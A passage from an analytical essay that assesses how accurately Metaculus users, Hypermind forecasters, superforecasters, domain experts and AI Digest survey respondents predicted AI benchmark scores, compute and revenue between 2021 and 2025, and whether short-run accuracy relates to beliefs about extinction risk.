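If the forecasts had no bias, about 17 of the 69 outcomes should fall in the lowest quarter of the forecast distribution, 35 in the middle half and 17 in the top quarter. The actual counts were 24, 29 and 16. The difference could be due to chance, and Prieto's formal test on the pooled questions found no evidence of bias. But every outcome in the top quarter was a benchmark score, while most outcomes in the lowest quarter were not. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing and publications, and these errors cancelled out in the total. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that.

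The pooled result therefore depends on the organisers' mix of questions. The average percentile was 63 for the benchmark questions and 27 for the rest. Prieto found that the gap between benchmarks and the other types was statistically significant, with some doubt about the economic questions. His tests overstate the evidence because they treat the questions as independent. The organisers often asked about the same quantity on two or three dates, so the 69 questions cover only about 30 quantities, and the 32 benchmark questions cover 13 benchmarks.

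### Where the errors came from

Forecasters often expected benchmark scores to stay the same. One question asked for the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. The median forecast was 57.4, roughly the top score at the time. A paper with a higher score came out about a month after forecasting closed, and the final figure was 58.7. The error was only 1.3 points, but forecasters had been so confident that the score wouldn't change that the outcome fell at the 97th percentile of their forecast.

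Forecasters made the opposite mistake with publications, expecting fast growth to continue. The median forecast was about 9,600 new papers on language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, but researchers posted about 8,100.

The worst errors on computing had little to do with AI. Forecasters expected the best graphics card in January 2022 to deliver 69 points of performance per dollar, but it delivered 23. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had driven up prices. Prieto regards both causes as temporary and therefore considers the evidence of bias on computing weaker. However, forecasts for the largest AI training run were also too high, by 20% for January 2022 and by 81% for February 2023.

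A percentile shows whether a forecast was too high or too low, but not by how much. The COCO and graphics card questions both produced extreme percentiles, although the COCO forecast was about 2% too low and the graphics card forecast was nearly three times too high.

Prieto notes that the results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. He is rightly cautious about this interpretation. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions are the most direct evidence about AI's abilities, but most came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

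### Accuracy and the forecast horizon

Higher is better on Metaculus's log score, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this kind on the site. If the logarithm is base 2, a score of 0.701 means that the forecast gave the actual result about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would have, and 2.17 means about 4.5 times as much.

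About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero, which Prieto described as narrowly beating chance. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, pointed out in the comments that this result is better than it sounds. Even a perfect forecast of the total of two dice beats one that gives every total the same probability only two times in three, because it scores worse when an unlikely total such as 2 or 12 comes up. He also thought the comparison with 2.17 was unfair, since many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their outcomes, which was unusual for the site. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

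A few extreme scores also affect the average. The two questions about graphics cards scored −8.07 and −5.67, and without them the average rises to 0.93. Two questions about the video game Montezuma's Revenge raise the average, with scores of 6.82 and 5.34. Both resolved at the lowest value the question allowed, where forecasters had placed much of their probability, so Prieto calls one of these scores "slightly fake".

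Prieto then tested whether accuracy changed with the forecast horizon, measured from the close of forecasting. He fitted a straight line to the log scores and found no effect, with a 95% interval for the slope of −0.002 to 0.002. Controlling for question type did not change this result.

That interval is wider than it looks, because the slope is the change in score per day. Over a year, 0.002 a day adds up to 0.73, slightly more than the tournament's average score. The data are therefore compatible with an extra year of horizon either eliminating the forecasters' advantage over an even spread or doubling it. The resolved questions had horizons of only about four months to two years. The tournament also included questions more than six years ahead, but those were still open in 2023.

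The regression uses log scores, so it can't detect a change in the direction of the errors. On the benchmark questions, that direction seems to have changed with the horizon.

| Date of outcome | Benchmark questions | Horizon | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 4 to 9 months | 77 |
| January 2022 | 10 | 11 to 12 months | 65 |
| February 2023 | 11 | 22 months | 47 |

Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress over a few months but were close to neutral over nearly two years. Without the two Montezuma's Revenge questions, the averages are 77, 73 and 52, so the pattern doesn't depend on them. It probably arose because forecasters expected no change in the short run but allowed for improvement by 2023. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, was 90.94 on all three dates, while the median forecasts were 90.74, 91.05 and 91.85. With so few separate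 benchmarks, this is only suggestive, but Prieto's finding that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress comes mostly from forecasts made about a year or less ahead.

### The earlier questions for safety experts

The tournament was open to all Metaculus users. In late 2019 and early 2020, the site had run another series of AI questions on a separate part of its website, where the forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. That earlier series is therefore more relevant for judging the safety community. Prieto looked at the 34 resolved questions, of which 23 were yes-or-no questions and 11 had numerical answers.

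He found no evidence of bias in either type. The average log score on the 11 quantity questions was 1.766, well above the tournament's 0.701. The yes-or-no forecasts also showed a very weak sign of underconfidence.

The higher score does not show that safety experts forecast better than the wider crowd. The two groups answered different questions, and the earlier set had only 11, so a few easy ones could account for the gap. The result also combines the experts' forecasts with those of top Metaculus users, so their contributions can't be separated. Errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out here too, and Prieto considered the set too small to divide by category.

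### Why the other analyses reached different conclusions

In July 2021 a volunteer researcher examined 64 resolved AI questions, using the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Prieto summarises the result as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

Most of that evidence came from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. A total that low would have a probability of about 2.5% if the questions were independent, which they are not. Some of these developments also required more than technical progress. One question required the result to be submitted to a journal, which might not happen even if a system reached the required performance, and nobody seemed to have attempted some of the other tasks.

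On the 16 questions about quantities, progress was faster than forecast in eight cases and slower in eight. Only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where we would expect eight. These forecasters were overconfident but had no overall bias toward predicting faster or slower progress.

The remaining seven questions were about the date of an event, and six of the events came earlier than forecast. This is weaker evidence that forecasters underestimated progress than it looks, because the sample favours early events, as did the list of achieved tasks from the 2016 survey. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that this can make even perfect forecasts look biased. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and about ten have happened by 2025. A grader who counts only settled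 questions in 2025 will see ten events, all of which happened, so the 20% forecasts will look much too low even if 20 of the 100 events happen by 2030, as predicted.

Even a few questions can produce the effect. Lehmann studied 2,018 yes-or-no questions on all subjects that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, for the same forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. He solves this by excluding every question whose scheduled date has not arrived. The 2021 researcher recognised the problem and checked all 41 date questions, including the unresolved ones. In that check, forecasters seemed, if anything, somewhat too confident that events would happen. Prieto's 69 questions avoid the problem because each was about a value on or by a fixed date, and the grader could look up that value whether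 progress had been fast or slow.

In May 2023, Metaculus (2023) published an analysis of 152 resolved AI questions, in response to a claim made that March that the Community Prediction was close to chance on AI. That claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions, slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always predicting 50%. Metaculus used all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions on AI, which are not the same 64 as in the 2021 analysis, and 88 questions about quantities or dates.

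| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Quantities and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to whole distributions. A forecast for a benchmark implies a probability that the result will be below 60%, another that it will be below 61%, and so on. The CRPS averages the Brier scores of these probabilities. Lower is better for both measures.

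Both of the site's forecasts clearly beat the baseline. Metaculus also showed by simulation that perfectly calibrated AI forecasts would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were highly uncertain. This is a fair answer to the charge that the forecasts were near chance, but 50% is an easy baseline to beat. In the smaller set behind the original claim, about 37% of events happened, and giving every event that probability would have scored 0.232. The extremised Metaculus Prediction did better on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on quantities and dates, where Mühlbacher found that the crowd's worst forecasts had been overconfident.

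These scores don't measure the direction of errors, so the 2023 results are compatible with both of the other analyses. Those analyses differ from each other, because the 2021 researcher found that fewer events happened on time than expected, while Prieto found that benchmark scores rose faster than expected. A crowd can make both errors if it overestimates how often specific developments will occur by a deadline and underestimates how quickly the best score on a known test will rise.

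### After 2023

Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress up to mid-2023. He did not assume they would continue to, because he thought they had probably learned from the experience and become more bullish. In August 2023 Metaculus opened a question on whether its Community Prediction would keep underestimating benchmark progress.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Metaculus's AI questions that resolved between 2024 and 2026. The platform's recent research is instead about how well AI systems forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* both compare bots with top human forecasters. Prieto's bias findings therefore describe forecasts made around 2021, and there is some reason to doubt that they still hold. When Epoch AI checked a different group's forecasts for 2025, the median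 was close to the outcome on four of five benchmarks.

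## Superforecasters and domain experts on benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its results are weak evidence on whether some kinds of forecaster do better than others. Two other projects selected their forecasters. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who works on AI safety, paid for forecasts of scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. In 2022 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues recruited superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, which included questions on two of the same benchmarks.

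### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

Steinhardt ran his contest on Hypermind, a site where forecasters earn money for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each benchmark by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Open Philanthropy funded $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark, so the average payout was about $80 per person per benchmark, spread over four years.

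Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, some at postgraduate level. The third benchmark tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a short video. The fourth measures robustness, or how often a model still recognises an image after an attacker has subtly altered it to cause a mistake. These were the results after one year:

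| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Signed error (points) | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 | Yes |
| Robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 | Yes |

The best MATH score at the time of the forecasts was 6.9%. Forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 points and the actual gain was 43.4, so the ratio of forecast to actual gain is 0.13, or 0.26 if gains are measured in log odds. The MMLU ratio depends on the starting model. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, lists 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with extra training, which gives a ratio of 0.24, and 43.9% for the standard version, which gives 0.56.

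Robustness was the only benchmark on which forecasters expected too much progress. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that models' capabilities were improving faster than expected and their resistance to attack more slowly. But the miss was under four points and inside the forecast interval, so it is weak evidence that forecasters are generally too optimistic about safety.

Timing accounts for much of the MATH error. Google released the 50.3% result, from its language model Minerva, on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had released the result a day later, the forecasts would have been about six points too high instead of 38 too low, and the underestimate would have first appeared in the 2023 results.

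Minerva's success came from combining several methods. Google trained an existing language model further on technical writing and had it work through problems step by step. The model also attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, which added almost 17 percentage points. Without these repeated attempts, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still far above the forecast.

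Low pay and Hypermind's limits on how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions may account for part of the miss. However, forecasters who did not face these problems also expected slow progress. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3%, a level that Minerva reached in 2022. Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, had also forecast the 2022 score. He thought afterwards that the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if the site had let him enter any distribution.

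Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters. Their median forecast for MATH in 2025 was 52%, and he wrote in 2021 that he wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have included 50%. People who worked on AI risk and followed the field closely therefore also underestimated progress, as the professional forecasters did. The next table compares the 2021 forecasts for MATH with the results.

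| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Outcome | Forecast ratio (points) | Forecast ratio (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 97.3% | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The 2025 outcome is for a set of 500 MATH problems that developers had adopted because models' scores on the full test were nearing the maximum. The forecast ratio rises in both log odds and points. Forecasters expected slow gains at first and faster gains later, but the largest gain came in the first year. Even over four years, they expected less than half of the progress that occurred.

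### The forecasts for 2023

By July 2022, Minerva's result had raised the Hypermind median forecast for MATH in June 2023 from 21% to 64.1%. That month, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU. A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with forecasts from Hypermind and Metaculus.

| Forecaster | MATH median | Error | MMLU median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
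| Steinhardt | 73% | +3.4 | 82% | −4.4 |
| Metaculus | 74% | +4.4 | Similar to Steinhardt's | About −4 |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | −5.5 | 72.5% | −13.9 |
| *Outcome* | *69.6%* | | *86.4%* | |

Steinhardt and his research group spent about an hour on his MATH forecast and estimated the answer in several ways. Scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, enough to reach 85% by June 2023. But progress on a new benchmark usually slows after the first big gain, and at 60% of the earlier pace the score would reach 71%. The group also listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as choosing better among its answers, and estimated how much each would add. This again gave about 71%. Steinhardt then raised his median to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was slightly more optimistic.

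The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Both are near the middle, as we would expect from a well-calibrated forecaster, though this is only two questions. On MMLU, the outcome was far outside the Hypermind distribution for the second year running. Steinhardt had warned in advance that the Hypermind median looked too low. Minerva was much better than the MMLU record-holder at the science and mathematics questions, so a model that combined their strengths would already have scored about 74%.

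The small overestimate on MATH depends on a rule about which results count. The 69.6% came from a paper by OpenAI researchers, who also reported a better way to choose among a model's answers. That method added about ten points, but they had trained it on data that the contest did not allow. If it had counted, the result would have been close to 80%, and both Steinhardt and Metaculus would have been too low. The rule was public beforehand, but Steinhardt was also the judge of any ambiguous cases on MATH, and he admitted that it was "a bit sketchy" to judge a question he was forecasting.

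The MMLU record came from GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. In a comment on Steinhardt's review, a participant in both Hypermind and Tetlock's tournament wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Outside forecasters were therefore trying to predict some results that a lab already had, and the people who knew those results were not supposed to disclose them.

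### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock's tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half domain experts. The experts typically worked on threats to humanity at universities, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers called for volunteers on a forum for effective altruists, in a post titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, so many of the AI experts probably belonged to the safety community, and some of the superforecasters may have too.

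Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. They wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether those who forecast the near future well had distinctive views about the long run.

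By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects that included AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and clean energy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three of the questions were about the language-model benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long passages. The table shows the probability each group gave to the scores that AI went on to achieve.

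| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 12.2% | 30.0% |

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, and superforecasters did so by more. The same was true of their forecasts for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

These percentages are best understood as the probability each group assigned to a score at least as high as the actual one, so unbiased forecasters would average 50% over many questions, not 100%. The experts' average of 30% is modestly below that, and with only three questions, chance could easily explain the gap. The superforecasters' average of 12% is harder to attribute to chance, but the errors on the three benchmarks are probably correlated, so they provide less evidence than three independent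 tests would.

Steinhardt had ranked the two groups in the same order in August 2023, before the outcomes were known. The tournament asked about scores in 2024 and 2030, so he used Metaculus's latest forecasts for 2024 in place of the actual scores. Their medians were 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU. He then calculated the probability, under Metaculus's forecasts, that each score would exceed each group's 95th percentile. If a group is well calibrated, scores should exceed its 95th percentile 5% of the time.

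| Chance of exceeding the group's 95th percentile, according to Metaculus | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| Domain experts | 15% | 30% |

By then, the Metaculus median for MMLU was a score that the superforecasters had considered almost out of reach. The experts' main fault was overconfidence. Their median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's forecast of 80.7% from about the same time. But their 95th percentile was 95% and Steinhardt's was 97.5%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a score above that. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, since most new forecasters make such intervals too narrow.

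Some of the experts' advantage came from knowing about recent results. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only 4.7 percentage points above Minerva's 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva result, which came out close to the first-round deadline, while the experts may have seen it in time. The superforecasters' later forecasts were much higher. During the debate, at least one participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

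In 2022 Steinhardt believed that experts were worse than professional forecasters at predicting AI, because the researchers he talked to had expected so little progress, but the tournament changed his mind. He suggests that experts who volunteer for a forecasting contest are better at forecasting than most of their colleagues, and that people think harder about a formal forecast with a small reward than about a casual remark. If he is right, we can't infer much from these experts' good result about AI researchers in general, whose answers to AI Impacts' survey that summer were poor.

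### Equal accuracy across all subjects

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but when the Forecasting Research Institute scored all 38 questions together, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

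Two clean energy questions help to explain why, since the experts missed by more than the superforecasters on both. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

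In both fields, experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on clean energy. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, so a few optimists answering both sets of questions don't explain the pattern. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technology they know best. If so, the AI experts did better partly because AI advanced unusually fast, and the same tendency would make their forecasts worse if progress slowed. Two energy questions and three related benchmarks are too few to test this explanation properly.

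Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. For example, a forecast that a rare disaster won't occur within two years is nearly always right, and a thoughtful forecaster who gives the disaster a 3% chance will usually score slightly worse.

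Neither rule would have predicted MATH scores well. Assuming no change from Minerva's score would have given a forecast of 50.3% for 2024, about 30 points below the experts' median, which was also too low. A straight line through the first two scores, rising 2.9 points a month, would have passed 100% before the end of 2023. The rules' success over the full set is a good reason to doubt that forecasting skill adds much on slow-moving questions, but not a reason to have used them to predict AI.

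The participants still did better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of participants' answers to each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There is weak evidence that these medians were slightly better than "no change", but they did not beat the trend rule.

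A median improves accuracy by cancelling errors that differ from person to person. If the true score is 80% and three people forecast 60%, 75% and 90%, they miss by 12 points on average, but their median misses by only 5. If all three forecasts were 15 points lower, the median would miss by 20, because an error that everyone shares does not cancel. Crowds can therefore be more accurate than their members across 38 questions and still underestimate progress on AI benchmarks.

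### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The experts assigned higher probabilities to catastrophe than the superforecasters did, especially to catastrophe from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. This disagreement matters for other research that uses the tournament's long-run forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, for example, treats them as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of a biological catastrophe, while noting that the two groups disagree substantially.

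The domain experts predicted AI benchmarks more accurately than the superforecasters and were also more worried about AI. Their short-run accuracy may not be a reason to give their worry more weight, because the two groups differed in many other ways. For instance, people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it, and they would then know more about benchmarks whether or not they were right about the danger.

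Comparing individuals gives a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute correlated participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

This does not prove that good forecasters have no special insight into long-run risk, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Luck in the measurements weakens any correlation:

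observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If lasting skill accounts for a fifth of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13 (0.3 × √0.2). With 169 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so a person could score well overall and still be badly wrong about language models.

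Even a perfect measure of short-run forecasting skill would not settle most of the disagreement about extinction. To predict human extinction from rapid progress on MATH, a forecaster must also believe that AI will surpass people in far more than exams, that people will fail to control it, and that the consequences will be fatal. The three benchmark questions tested none of these beliefs.

The benchmark results are evidence about the speed of progress, which is one part of the argument. They give a superforecaster reason to raise a low estimate of extinction risk if it was low mainly because powerful AI seemed a long way off, but not if the superforecaster expected powerful AI soon and thought people would keep it under control. Participants' estimates of extinction risk combine these judgements in a single number, so a short-run record cannot show which judgement was wrong.

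The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from other forecasters in their views about extinction.

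## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The experts and superforecasters in Tetlock's tournament forecast AI progress several years ahead. One-year forecasts should be easier, because they leave less time for an unexpected advance like Minerva. People in and around the AI safety community published one-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026, though most of the 2026 forecasts have not resolved yet.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

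The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey mostly expected AGI soon and saw a serious risk of catastrophe, so they are close to a direct sample of the safety community. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Respondents volunteered, so the sample probably leans towards people who enjoy forecasting.

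The survey's respondents forecast the best score any AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. Respondents also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. The remaining questions were about OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks and public concern.

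Revenue grows by multiples, so its forecast ratio compares doublings. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion:

forecast growth = log₂(16 ÷ 4.7) = 1.77 doublings

actual growth = log₂(30.4 ÷ 4.7) = 2.69 doublings

forecast ratio = 1.77 ÷ 2.69 = 0.66

The next table gives the ratio for each question, using the outcomes that Epoch AI published and measuring gains on the benchmarks in points.

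| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.66 |

The geometric mean of the five benchmark ratios is 0.87, so respondents expected a little less progress than occurred. They did much better than forecasters in the first year of Steinhardt's contest, who expected only 13% of the gain on MATH. The 0.87 average is weak evidence of bias, because the five scores tend to move together and two of the four underestimates were tiny.

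The Cybench forecast was the clearest miss. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents wrote and found two likely causes. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard without checking how fast scores were already rising. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

Respondents overestimated the top score on SWE-Bench Verified. Some pointed out that AI companies worked hard to improve this score, and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores begin to climb. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the best score stopped near 81%. When it pooled the results of many models, it found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them.

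The outcomes for RE-Bench and OSWorld are inexact. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the true best score may have been higher, which would lower the ratio. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting score and outcome come from partly different tests. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. With the earlier figure, the ratio would be 0.85.

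### Stale baselines and the arrival of o3

Several of the starting values shown to respondents were out of date. For revenue, the organisers used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $6.4 billion. Correcting the starting value can make the forecast look better or worse, depending on whether respondents had a dollar amount or a growth rate in mind. If they meant $16 billion, they expected only 1.32 doublings from $6.4 billion, when 2.25 occurred, and the ratio of forecast to actual doublings falls to 0.59. If they meant a growth rate, they would have multiplied $6.4 billion by the same 3.4 and forecast about $22 billion, and the ratio rises to 0.79.

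The growth-rate reading is more plausible, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to grow two or three times a year. Under either reading, they underestimated revenue. Respondents had seen in the survey that OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025, which implied a higher annualized figure by December. A median forecast of $16 billion for three companies left little room for OpenAI to exceed its projection or for Anthropic to grow quickly.

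Benchmark scores also changed before the survey closed, or had already changed without the organisers' knowledge. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model.

| Measure | Corrected start | Ratio with the original start | Ratio with the corrected start |
|---|---|---|---|
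| Revenue, same dollar forecast | $6.4 billion | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Revenue, same growth forecast | $6.4 billion | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 62% | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| Cybench | 45% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The corrected starting score for SWE-Bench Verified is 62%, the record by the end of December 2024. Binksmith and colleagues rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 because it counted the best of five attempts at each problem, while the survey's rules allowed only one.

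OpenAI announced o3 in late December 2024, while the survey was open. The largest effect was on FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from 2% to 24% less than two months after the benchmark came out. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 11%, about 30 points below the eventual outcome and less than o3 had already scored. After the announcement, the median forecast was roughly 51%, about 10 points too high.

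The overall median of 40% was therefore almost exactly right only because it mixed two groups that missed in opposite directions. The early group, starting from 2%, expected less than a quarter of the gain that followed, while the late group, starting from 24%, expected about 1.6 times the gain that followed. A different mix of early and late answers would have moved the median well away from the outcome, so its accuracy is poor evidence that the forecasters understood how fast AI was improving in mathematics.

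The late group had also seen o3's score of 24% from OpenAI's own test, but Epoch AI, which used its own tests to decide the outcome, measured o3 at 18.7%. The group would still have been too optimistic if it had started from 18.7%. Epoch AI's reviewer was too optimistic as well, having predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

### Confidence, and beliefs about AGI

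Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and between a third and two fifths did so on each question.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Annualized revenue | 57.7% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, so the respondents show no sign of general overconfidence about test scores. The domain experts in Tetlock's tournament, by contrast, gave ranges for MATH that were too narrow. The respondents' revenue ranges were too narrow or too low, but each row is only one event. If revenue had been $18 billion, most of the ranges would have contained it, and the respondents would have looked well calibrated or even too cautious.

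The survey also provides a small test of whether people who expect AGI soon are better at forecasting the next year. Respondents who expected it by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher being better. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

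This result weakens an inference in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which suggests that a naive reading would put AI on course to reach human level by 2030, since the median respondent expected that date and was about right on benchmarks. Respondents who expected a later date were about as accurate, so the same reasoning would support their date equally well. People can agree about next year's scores and disagree about how much the scores matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree partly about whether benchmark gains bring AGI closer.

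Three named forecasters from the AI Futures Project did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 on the leaderboard, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among the 138 people who forecast before o3. All three gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. Vollmer did worst on SWE-Bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. Because they chose to be named, their ranks are weak evidence about the rest of the group. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method.

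Cotra, who finished third, had also answered before o3. She reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she somewhat overestimated scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also reports forecasting revenue of $17 billion, which, like nearly everyone's forecast, was much too low. She had misread the revenue question as asking for the year's total, but decided that this didn't explain the error, because she had probably just multiplied the starting figure she was given.

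### Forecasts for the end of 2026

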